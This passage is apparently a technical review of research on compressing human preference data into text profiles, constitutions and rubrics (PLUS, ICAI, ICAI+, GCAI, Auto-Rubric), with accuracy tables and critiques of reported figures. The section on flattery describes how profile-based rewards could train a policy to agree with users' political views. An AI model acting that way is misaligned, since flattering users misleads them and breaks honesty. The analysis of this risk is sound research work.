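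In a simulated dataset called Pets, half of the users prefer responses about dogs and half prefer responses about cats. Before training, the summariser sometimes wrote that a user liked short, factual information, or valued playfulness and loyalty, which could apply to either group. After training, it wrote that a user wanted information about cats and not about dogs.

### What PLUS gained, and for whom

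Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on Pets, on two datasets built from UltraFeedback, and on PRISM. The simulated UltraFeedback users cared about either helpfulness or honesty in one dataset, and about some combination of four qualities in the other. The researchers kept only the pairs on which these users disagreed. They also tested the Pets models on users choosing between birds and rabbits, two animals that had not appeared in training.

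The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly with reward models of 0.5 billion parameters. The vector method compresses a user's history into 512 numbers. The method in the last row used the simulated users' true preferences or, for PRISM, people's own ratings of what they wanted from an assistant.

| Reward model's input | Pets | Pets, new animals | UltraFeedback, two qualities | UltraFeedback, four qualities | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users |
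|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| No profile, range of scores | 46.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Vector | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Full history | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summary | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS summary | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| True or stated preferences | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

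On UltraFeedback, PLUS clearly beat the alternatives. It also did better than giving the reward model the user's full history, even when that model was larger. With two qualities, PLUS with a 3-billion-parameter reward model reached 69.9%, while a 7-billion-parameter model given the full history reached 61.8%. The full history contains everything in the summary, but the reward model has to find the relevant parts itself.

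When the animals changed, the vector's accuracy fell the most, from 100% to 44.8%, presumably because its numbers had come to represent "cats" or "dogs". Accuracy with the full history fell to 72.5%, while PLUS stayed at 93.7%. The untrained summary reached 85.8%, and both summaries' margins of error were about ten points, so much of PLUS's advantage may come from using words rather than from training the summariser.

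Training both models together mattered more on the UltraFeedback data. With two qualities, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4o's summaries was only 59.3% accurate. Training only the summariser produced accuracies between 42% and 53%. The method also worked when the summariser saw only the chosen responses, presented as ordinary past conversations. Accuracy was then 68.3% with two qualities and 62.5% with four.

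The paper's headline percentages mix different measures. It claims an improvement of 11% to 77% over a single reward. The 11% is a relative gain on UltraFeedback, equal to about six percentage points. On Pets, the reported accuracies imply a gain of 56 points, or 126% in relative terms, so neither measure gives 77%. The paper also claims a 25% improvement over the best personalised alternative for new users and topics. With new animals, PLUS outperformed using the full history by 21 points, or 29% in relative terms.

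Real people were much harder to predict. For known PRISM users in new conversations, PLUS was 3.1 points more accurate than a single reward, a relative gain of about 5%. The test set had about 1,000 comparisons, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and chance could account for much of the difference. For new users, PLUS was 3.2 points less accurate than a single reward. Nam and colleagues suggest that the single reward did well by matching the majority's preferences, and that PRISM is too small given how varied its users are.

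This and the results from Eldagla and colleagues give little reason to expect large gains from personal profiles on current datasets. The people in PRISM may share most of their preferences, or three past conversations may reveal too little about them. More data per person would help only in the second case.

### Using the profiles with other models

Unlike a vector, a text profile can go into the prompt of a model that had no part in its training. Nam and colleagues gave PLUS profiles to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and asked them to predict PRISM users' choices. On controversial topics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 73.0%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 69.1% to 72.3%. For new users, GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 stayed at 74.4%. The higher a model's accuracy was without a profile, the less the profile helped. GPT-4.1 without a profile predicted new users' choices better than GPT-4o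 did with one.

The researchers also had both models write responses with and without the profiles. The personalised responses won 72% of all comparisons for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1, where 50% would be an even match. A reward model, not the users, judged the responses based on each person's stated preferences. A model of this kind had predicted only 62.3% of new users' real choices. The judge may also have favoured responses that openly referred to the user's stated values, as some of the personalised ones did.

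### What each form leaves out

A vector can express only combinations of the shared scores. If none of the scores depends on units of measurement, no set of weights can record that someone wants distances in kilometres. With more scores, a vector can record more such preferences, but each user then has to provide more comparisons, and rare preferences may still not have a score of their own.

A text profile has no such limit. It can record that someone wants kilometres, or prefers short answers about code and long ones about history. But the text affects the reward model's scores only if the model has learned to use it. That is why trained summaries failed when Nam and colleagues left the reward model unchanged.

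Training can also make text profiles narrower. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a summariser that combined a record of users' activities with other sources. When it was rewarded for raising the probability of the correct prediction, it wrote mostly about the activities and left out subtler information that had little effect on the reward. PLUS uses the same kind of reward, so its profiles could lose details that are very important to a particular user but rarely matter in training.

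This reward does not measure whether a profile is true. Suppose a user asks three questions about childcare, and the summariser writes that she is a mother who likes warm, simple answers. If such guesses improve predictions on average, training encourages them, even if this user is a paediatrician who wants technical detail. Vectors can have the same problem, because similar histories produce similar weights, but the user can see the mistake in a text profile.

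Many of the PRISM profiles are bland. Several say the user likes detailed, balanced answers, which would describe a large share of people. One says "the assistant prefers clear explanations", where "the assistant" is apparently a mistake for "the user".

### Privacy and the power to edit a profile

Anyone who has the reward model can use a person's vector to score pairs of political or medical answers and see which ones that person would prefer, even though the vector may look anonymous. A text profile can be read directly, so a leak would do immediate harm. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training. This helps with names and diagnoses, but not with the risk Gârbacea describes, that the preferences themselves are revealing.

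A readable profile makes a leak worse, but it also lets users check what a system has recorded about them. Nam and colleagues propose showing people their profiles and letting them edit or delete parts. A vector is much harder to inspect. Eldagla and colleagues show that remixing their shared scores and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single weight has no meaning by itself. They also tried to name the learned directions by comparing them with examples of qualities such as confidence and repetition. For repetition, the directions from examples written by two different language models had a cosine similarity of −0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The two directions therefore had little in common, and even the sign of the label could depend on which model wrote the examples.

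Letting users edit a profile gives them control only if the edits last and change the reward. A summariser that rereads the same conversations may put a deleted sentence back. The reward model has also learned from the summariser's phrasing, so it may respond less to a sentence the user wrote. A developer could test the effect of edits by reversing a statement in the profile and checking whether the scores change.

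Asking people what they want is a simpler option. Before using the assistants, PRISM participants rated the importance of eight qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety. A reward model given these ratings was 62.6% accurate for known users, almost the same as PLUS, and 62.3% accurate for new users, 2.6 points better than PLUS. The ratings required no record of past conversations, and people knew what they had disclosed. But people cannot always describe their preferences, and eight ratings leave out most of what a written profile could include.

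### The risk of flattery

A profile could teach a policy to tell users what they want to hear. If someone reliably chooses answers that agree with their politics, that habit helps predict their choices, just as a preference for short answers does. Training will tend to put both into the profile, and a policy rewarded according to that profile will learn to agree with the user.

Personalisation can also expose a user to more views. When Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether Jesus is the Son of God, the default response described the Christian belief. With a profile that specified balanced answers and caution about uncertain claims, the response also included Jewish, Muslim and secular views. A user who values being challenged could include that preference in a profile too.

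Developers could reduce the risk by limiting profiles to matters such as tone and length, in line with Gârbacea's proposal to keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. This limit is easier to enforce in text than in a vector, because a reviewer can delete a sentence about the user's beliefs. But a sentence that seems harmless, such as "prefers answers that question official advice", can still change a policy's answers about vaccines. A reviewer may miss this, so developers would also need to test the policy on the same factual questions with opposing profiles and check that the facts stay the same.

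## Compressing a dataset into written principles

Text can describe the preferences in a whole dataset as well as those of one person. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting from judgments that people have already made and looking for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce them. A developer who reads the list before training a model on the judgments might notice, for example, that annotators rewarded long-winded answers, which the model could learn to give.

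### Searching for a short list

Findeis and colleagues treat the task as a compression problem. The best constitution c is the one that maximises

agreement(original choices, choices of a judge that follows c), with at most n principles in c

Agreement here is another name for reconstruction accuracy. Nobody can try every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm, called ICAI for short, builds one in steps:

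1. A language model reads a comparison, including which response won, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every comparison.
2. The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one at random from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison. It votes for the first response or the second, or marks the principle as not relevant.
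4. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons or that don't help. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.
5. A judge reads the finished constitution and picks a winner in each comparison.

Suppose a principle about politeness applies to 40 of 100 comparisons and matches the human choice in 28 of them. Its score is 28 − 12 = 16. A principle about hashtags that applies to three comparisons and matches the human choice every time would score only 3, and the 10% rule would remove it anyway. Without the testing and selection steps, performance fell on every dataset in the team's ablation study, and on reversed labels the judge did no better than chance.

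Like the feature vectors described earlier, a constitution can take up more space than the labels it helps to reproduce, but it reduces how much a person has to read.

### How well the principles reproduce people's choices

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on three artificial datasets of 30 comparisons each. One followed arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Another favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels. Constitutions improved the judge's agreement with the arbitrary and reversed labels. The judge already did well on the ordinary labels without a constitution.

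AlpacaEval contains 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. Researchers made constitutions, or lists of written principles, from 65 of these comparisons, tested them on another 65, and repeated the experiment six times. GPT-4o predicted the annotators' choices about as accurately with a constitution as without one, presumably because its training had already taught it what most annotators like. High accuracy on such data is therefore little evidence of how good the constitution is.

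Reversing all the labels gives a more informative test. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. In a larger version with 324 comparisons for each purpose, it matched 34% and 61%. But if GPT-4o had simply picked the opposite of its usual choice each time, it would have matched 73% in the smaller experiment and 66% in the larger one, so the results show only that the constitutions conveyed the reversal. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with constitutions that GPT-4o had written.

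The remaining experiments had too little data for separate test sets. Findeis and colleagues wrote a three-principle constitution for each of two Chatbot Arena users, who had 9 and 12 recorded choices. Each constitution helped the judge reproduce the choices of the user it was written for, but not the other user's. With so few choices, some principles will fit by chance.

In the PRISM data, the team examined two groups of people born in different regions. One group ranked Mistral-7B unusually high, and the other ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. The constitutions suggested that the first group liked concise answers and the second wanted more detail. However, the team used only comparisons in which the first group chose Mistral-7B or the second rejected Llama-2-7B. The principles may therefore describe how these models write rather than how the two groups differ.

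ICAI can also help find biases. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. Where it applied, "provides a numbered list format" predicted the human choice 73% of the time on AlpacaEval, 72% on PRISM and 62% on Chatbot Arena. A principle favouring overly long responses applied to about 97% of comparisons on PRISM and Chatbot Arena but was right only 57% to 58% of the time. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle that predicts choices need not be the reason for them. For example, people may have chosen longer answers because they were more complete.

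### One list, two verdicts

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child, and a constitution has three principles:

1. Select the more accurate response.
2. Select the shorter response.
3. Select the friendlier response.

Response A gives the right dose for the child in a long, formal paragraph. Response B is short and friendly but gives the adult dose. An executor that counts how many principles favor each response chooses B, two to one. A judge that reads the same list may choose A, because the wrong dose could harm the child. Both executors applied every principle correctly, and the written principles aren't enough to determine which verdict is right.

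The list could include weights. Suppose that, where they apply, the three principles match people's choices 80%, 55% and 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, each principle's weight should be log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), or 1.39, 0.20 and 0.41. The first principle's vote for A then outweighs the other two votes for B by 1.39 to 0.61, and the estimated chance that people prefer A is about 69%. If all three principles were 60% accurate, they would have equal weights and B would win.

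Fixed weights still wouldn't adjust to context. If the parent had asked for ideas for a kitten's name, friendliness might reasonably outweigh accuracy. A strict order of priority would let a trivial difference in accuracy override large differences in length and tone, and the votes don't record how big a difference is. The outcome can also depend on whether a principle is marked as applicable. If two responses are both accurate enough, one annotator model might mark the first principle as not applicable while another votes for the slightly more precise response.

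### A judge compared with a majority vote

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator turns each principle into votes on the comparisons, and an executor produces the final verdicts. They measured how much the executor matters. They also define a principle's coverage as the share of comparisons to which it applies, and its accuracy as the share of those on which it matches the human choice. The politeness principle above has 40% coverage and 70% accuracy.

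The team tested all 18 combinations of six language models and three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), with 30 principles in each constitution. On held-out comparisons, a judge that read the constitution reproduced 64.5% of human choices on average, while a majority vote over the same principles reproduced 60.7%. The majority vote had reached 69.5% on the training data, so much of its apparent success came from principles that happened to fit that data.

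The two executors, the judge and the majority vote, agreed on only 73.4% of held-out comparisons. Each comparison has two responses, so when the executors disagreed, exactly one matched the human choice. The averages therefore imply that only the judge was right on about 15% of comparisons, only the majority vote on 11%, and neither on 24%. The judge was right in about 57% of the disagreements.

Some of the judge's advantage may not come from the constitution. A language model can fill gaps in a vague list of principles with its own idea of a good answer, which improves accuracy but makes the list a worse explanation of the verdicts. The main results do not include a judge without a constitution, so it is unclear how much of the 64.5% depended on the principles.

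### Rewriting weak principles

Many ICAI principles were too narrow to be useful, such as one that favoured "more specific hashtags". Others were so vague that the executor had to decide what they meant. Clifford and colleagues refined the method into ICAI+, which tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training comparisons. In most runs, it discards principles with less than 55% accuracy or very low coverage. A language model rewrites principles with accuracy between 55% and 65% after seeing comparisons where they succeeded and failed.

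The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. One favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Such exceptions put some of the missing context into the text, so the executor has less to supply. The table shows average accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Executor | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the principles | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
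| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Refinement helped the single decision tree most and almost closed the gap between the majority vote and the judge. Agreement between the vote and the judge rose to 78.4%, so they still disagreed on more than one comparison in five. The averages are uncertain by about two points for accuracy and four for agreement, so the small differences in the table mean little. Still, the results suggest that a developer can use a transparent voting rule without losing much accuracy if the principles are good enough.

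Better principles helped the judge much less. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the selected principles' coverage rose from about 17% to 50% and their accuracy from about 60% to 62%, but the judge improved by only one point. Thirty broad principles may mostly repeat one another, and neither coverage nor accuracy measures how much a principle adds to the rest of the list.

The results for decision trees have a mathematical explanation. A decision tree tests one principle at a time and branches on the outcome. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over d principles exactly, where d is odd. For 31 principles, that is at least 32,768 end points. A tree small enough to read can therefore use only a few principles for each verdict, so it will represent people's choices badly if they weigh many small considerations at once.

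A constitution that predicts well may still give a misleading picture of what people value. Clifford and colleagues compared two constitutions for PRISM whose judges were 65.7% and 66.0% accurate. DeepSeek v3.1 produced one, which included principles about understanding the user's concern and about personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini produced the other, which favoured inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow. Someone who read only the first could form a very different idea of what PRISM participants wanted from someone who read only the second.

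### Different models interpret a principle differently

The choice of annotator model also affects how a principle is applied. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same principles to the same comparisons. For unrefined principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle was relevant. When both marked it as relevant, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the 72.2% figure as 73.0%, but its tables show that 73.0% is the result for refined principles (ICAI+). Refinement therefore made almost no difference to how consistently models interpreted a principle.

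Part of the disagreement is inconsistency within a single model, which gave the same vote in repeated runs only 80.5% of the time. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for much of the rest. Pairs of models that included it agreed on 66% of votes, while other pairs averaged 75%. A developer who switches to a different judge, especially a smaller one, would therefore have to test the constitution again. However, Findeis and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models could follow a constitution written by GPT-4o, though with some loss of accuracy.

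### Finding features before guessing at reasons

ICAI uses a language model to guess why someone made a choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first looks for ways the two responses in a pair differ, then checks which differences predict people's choices. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair.

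To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five response pairs in which the feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the feature's measured values well enough. Finally, a logistic regression that controls for the difference in response length gives each feature a weight showing how well it predicts people's choices.

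This provides the weights that a plain constitution leaves out. It also separates the preferences a dataset could reveal from those that people expressed. If both responses in every pair are formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality, however many the developer collects. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model to write responses with diverse values, which differed more in content. The two datasets can therefore support different principles even though their annotators received the same instructions.

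Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured how well a few readable features predicted preferences using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and reward models trained on the same data averaged 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing.

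The team also compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment annotators had written, which the method had not used. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore often capture something annotators noticed, but the high rate for random features suggests that some matches are loose.

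A single weight can still be wrong for a particular prompt. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain the drop. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. But a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

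### Harmful preferences and relabelling

The method also showed that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals. A refusal lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the strongest examples, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Avoiding sexual content lowered the chance by 14 points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. A developer who combines the two datasets would be training on contradictory labels.

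Movva and colleagues report that ICAI missed the preference against refusals. By default, ICAI excludes principles that are rarely relevant, which could hide other serious problems. The feature for avoiding sexual content, for example, was present in only 9% of the Chatbot Arena pairs.

The team then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on the original and edited data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points, which the paper misreports as 37%. Performance in other areas, such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

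Even after relabelling, the reward model was wrong on more than half of the safety questions. The edited dataset also no longer faithfully records what users chose, because the researchers replaced some of the users' choices with safer ones. Few people would object to that here, but the same technique could remove any preference a developer dislikes. Because the features are named, a developer can publish which ones it changed so that others can challenge the decision.

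Naming features also lets developers limit personalisation to harmless matters. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning a personal weight for this feature alone, from up to 16 of a person's conversations, improved AUC on that person's other choices by about 1.1%. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from more general personal weights on the same dataset, so it may be easier to personalise one feature that is known to divide people.

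### Adding reasons and values that choices don't record

All these methods have to infer people's reasons from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the inferences. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into named dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. After each choice, the system shows the person its inferences as statements, which they can confirm, change or remove.

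The named dimensions predicted new choices better than random directions did in experiments where 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. People's corrections could improve the predictions further. The experiments did not cover language model responses, and these may be harder to describe. Fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between such responses, while ten captured 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas and films.

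Another option is to use reasons that annotators have already written. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both responses, the assistant politely says it doesn't understand. The annotator preferred the longer response, explaining that the shorter one seemed dismissive when it asked the user to rephrase the problem "in English". A model trained only on the choice might instead learn to favor detail.

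Bell and colleagues developed Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which turns reasons for preferring one response over another into principles, groups similar principles, and keeps those that best predict people's choices. Wang and colleagues had found that training a model to write out reasons before choosing the better response lowered its accuracy, but GCAI uses reasons only to find principles.

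GCAI also uses statements from the PRISM survey, in which people described, before using any AI systems, how such systems should behave. These statements cover concerns that rarely come up in ordinary comparisons. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. If a model already avoids hateful language, annotators will seldom see two responses that differ in that respect, so their choices can't show how much they care about it.

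The team compared a GCAI constitution with one from ICAI, each with ten principles. The ICAI list was mostly about clear and detailed answers, while the GCAI list also covered accuracy, bias and harmful information. Of 51 people who read both, 41 preferred the GCAI constitution for themselves and 10 the ICAI one. But 50 other people who rated the principles one at a time had no clear overall preference, and the largest differences favoured ICAI. The results probably differed because people had nothing against the ICAI principles but noticed what was missing when they saw the two lists together.

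This comparison doesn't show whether written reasons helped, because GCAI also drew on a second dataset. All 70 survey comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the GCAI constitution, and those subjects come up much more often in the value statements than in the reasons. The survey measured which constitution people liked, not how well each one reconstructs their choices.

Bell and colleagues then trained two copies of Mistral-7B, one with each constitution. The models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, 62.4% for GCAI and 62.1% for ICAI. But when the models were given 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's responses and 37% of the ICAI model's.

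Principles drawn from value statements have no recorded choices to test them against. GCAI ranks the principles by how similar the statements in each group are, which is only a rough sign of agreement. Nobody who contributed a statement has seen the final wording, so Bell and colleagues recommend that the people affected discuss and approve a constitution before a developer trains a model on it.

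## Rubrics learned from a few dozen comparisons

Auto-Rubric, introduced by Lipeng Xie and colleagues in October 2025, condenses preference data further than any constitution described so far. It uses 70 comparisons to write a single rubric. With this rubric in its prompt, a modest-sized language model outscored a reward model trained in the usual way on several benchmarks. Xie and colleagues conclude that the information in preference data is "highly compressible". But the language model had already learned a lot about good answers before it was given the rubric, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the 70 comparisons contributed.

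### How Auto-Rubric writes a rubric

The method works in five steps:

1. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, reads a prompt, two responses and the recorded choice, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. The model judges the same pair again with only the criteria to guide it.
3. If the verdict differs from the recorded choice, the model receives a description of the failure and rewrites the criteria. It can try up to ten times.
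4. After each batch of ten pairs, the method adds criteria to a core set if they make the set more varied. It stops after two batches in a row bring too little improvement.
5. The model sorts the core set under five headings, each with a few concrete checks.

The method stopped after seven batches on the HelpSteer3-Preference data, having used about 1.5% of the comparisons. The five headings were factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clear structure, thorough coverage, and consistency with the tone and context. One check under compliance is to follow format and length limits exactly.

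After revision, the criteria matched the recorded choice on 95.8% of pairs, up from 86.1%. The model had seen these pairs and their labels when it wrote the criteria, so these figures don't measure how well the criteria predict new choices. When people repeat their own judgments, they agree with themselves less than 95.8% of the time, so some criteria probably fit choices that were partly chance.

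### How the coding rate measures variety

To measure variety, an embedding model turns each criterion into a vector v, so that criteria with similar wording get similar vectors. The coding rate of n criteria is

R = ½ log det(I + (1/(nε²)) Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant, which grows as the vectors spread out in more directions. The tolerance ε controls how much detail counts, and the developers set it to 0.5.

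Suppose the vectors are two-dimensional and have length one. For the single criterion (1, 0), the matrix has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, so R = ½ log 5, or about 0.80. The table shows how R changes as more criteria are added.

| Criteria in the set | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) and an exact copy | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) | 0.84 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.10 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and any third criterion | 1.07 |

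Adding a near-duplicate criterion raises the rate by only 0.03, while adding one with a perpendicular vector raises it by 0.29. Once the set covers both directions, a third criterion lowers the rate, because the formula divides by n, the number of criteria. The method therefore avoids filling the rubric with rewordings of a single criterion such as "be clear".

Auto-Rubric reports that the coding rate stopped rising at about 60 criteria, and takes this as a sign that a small set of standards governs people's preferences. But the formula would level off regardless of what people prefer. For vectors of length one and ε = 0.5, the coding rate cannot exceed 2, and 60 criteria with nothing in common would already reach 30 × log(1 + 4/60), or about 1.94.

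The coding rate also doesn't depend on people's choices. A criterion about lemon ice cream would add variety to the set even if it helped predict almost none of those choices. "Prefer the shorter response" and "prefer the longer response" share most of their words, so an embedding model may represent them as near-duplicates even though they lead to opposite verdicts.

### Accuracy with and without the rubric

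The developers tested the rubric on four benchmarks, including JudgeBench, which was designed to test language models as judges. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first six rows use Qwen3-8B as the judge, and the last two show conventional reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one based on the same Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
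|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 92.93 | 74.37 | 86.90 | 73.14 | 81.84 |
| Five example comparisons | 90.18 | 72.57 | 86.83 | 67.71 | 79.32 |
| Standard Arena-Hard instructions | 85.63 | 78.93 | 85.88 | 78.57 | 82.25 |
| ICAI | 93.13 | 79.73 | 88.24 | 76.71 | 84.45 |
| Auto-Rubric, HelpSteer3 | 93.50 | 80.91 | 88.28 | 75.71 | 84.60 |
| Auto-Rubric, UltraFeedback | 93.10 | 80.54 | 88.60 | 75.43 | 84.42 |
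| Skywork reward model, same base | 93.70 | 78.20 | 82.60 | 73.40 | 81.98 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama base and more data | 97.80 | 86.50 | 96.00 | 83.40 | 90.93 |

The rubric raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 74.37% to 80.91%, removing about a quarter of its errors. The reward model trained from the same base model scored 78.20%. Five runs with different samples of comparisons gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, so the gain did not depend on which comparisons were sampled.

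The judge achieved most of this accuracy without the rubric, though. Guessing scores about 25% on RewardBench 2, and the judge alone achieved 88% of the improvement over guessing that it achieved with the rubric. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the judge without a rubric was about as accurate as the trained reward model. Unlike a conventional reward model, it also reasoned at length before each verdict and, on RewardBench 2, took a majority of ten votes.

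The comparison on RewardBench 2 may also overstate the rubric's advantage. For Qwen3-32B with the rubric, the developers report an overall score of 82.27%, but the unweighted average of the six category scores they list is 79.4%. The overall score apparently gives larger categories more weight. If the trained reward model's 78.20% is an unweighted average, scoring both models the same way could eliminate the smaller judge's 2.7-point lead.

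ICAI, an earlier method for extracting principles, did nearly as well as Auto-Rubric on average with Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-14B, it scored 85.55%, against 84.57% for the HelpSteer3 rubric. Auto-Rubric was clearly ahead with Qwen3-32B, mainly because of its results on JudgeBench. The standard Arena-Hard instructions, which are not learned from preference data, produced about 70% of Auto-Rubric's gain on RewardBench 2 with the smallest judge. But they lowered accuracy on RewardBench by seven points, so the learned rubric was a better all-round choice.

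### Which steps made the difference

The developers removed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Criteria selected at random | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Criteria never revised | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Criteria revised without checking the verdict | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Flat list without headings | 81.14 | 87.41 |
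| Full method | 82.27 | 88.11 |

Randomly selected criteria produced more than half of the gain on RewardBench 2. Selecting criteria by coding rate added about three points, so avoiding repetition is useful even if the measure is unrelated to people's choices.

On RewardBench 2, revising the rubric without checking the verdict against the recorded choice scored only 0.29 points less than the full method, about the size of the variation between runs. On RM-Bench, unchecked revision did no better than having no rubric, and the check added 2.3 points. The RM-Bench result is therefore better evidence that the recorded choices helped.

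The rubric also helped beyond the general conversations it came from. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-32B improved by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on maths and about 2 on code. In one code problem, the judge without a rubric overlooked that a function returned the wrong type of value, but it noticed the error when the rubric instructed it to follow requirements strictly. Accuracy did not improve on questions where a safe response was appropriate. On the hardest chat pairs, which test whether a judge can resist an attractive style, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 50.9%, which is still only about as good as random guessing.

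### Training a policy with the rubric

In another experiment, the developers had the rubric-guided judge label pairs of responses to WildChat prompts, which come from real conversations with ChatGPT. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these labels with DPO. The resulting policy won 54.2% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, slightly less than the 55.1% won by a policy trained with a Skywork reward model.

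The order changed with style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. The rubric policy then scored 57.0% and the Skywork policy 50.3%. The difference was much smaller on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the rubric policy scored 42.2% and the Skywork policy 41.5% after a correction for length.

These results suggest that the rubric policy relied less on long, heavily formatted answers. The developers took the competing policies' results from another paper, so details other than the reward may have differed. They did not include a policy trained with the same judge but no rubric, which would have shown whether the rubric caused the improvement. Language models, rather than people, chose the winners in the benchmarks.

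### Do 70 comparisons contain people's preferences?

Seventy choices between two responses contain at most 70 bits of information. Everything else in the rubric comes from the prompts, the responses and the model that wrote the criteria. A few bits can still be very useful when a judge can already apply most of the relevant standards and only has to learn which ones matter. This would explain why such a small sample works, but it would also mean that the rubric mainly selects among those standards.

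UltraFeedback provides some support for this explanation. Its comparisons were labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, yet the rubric learned from them was almost as effective as the one from HelpSteer3. The criteria in both rubrics are mostly accuracy, compliance, clarity and depth. If the benefit had depended on details of what particular people wanted, switching from human to GPT-4 labels should have made more difference, unless GPT-4 shares most of those preferences.

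Results with weaker judges also count against strong compression. The HelpSteer3 rubric raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 43.80% to only 45.36%. The Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.50% after training on 40 million comparisons, judging by its name. Part of the gap may be due to the small Llama model being a poor prompted judge, but the model evidently learned a great deal from the larger dataset that it did not get from the rubric.

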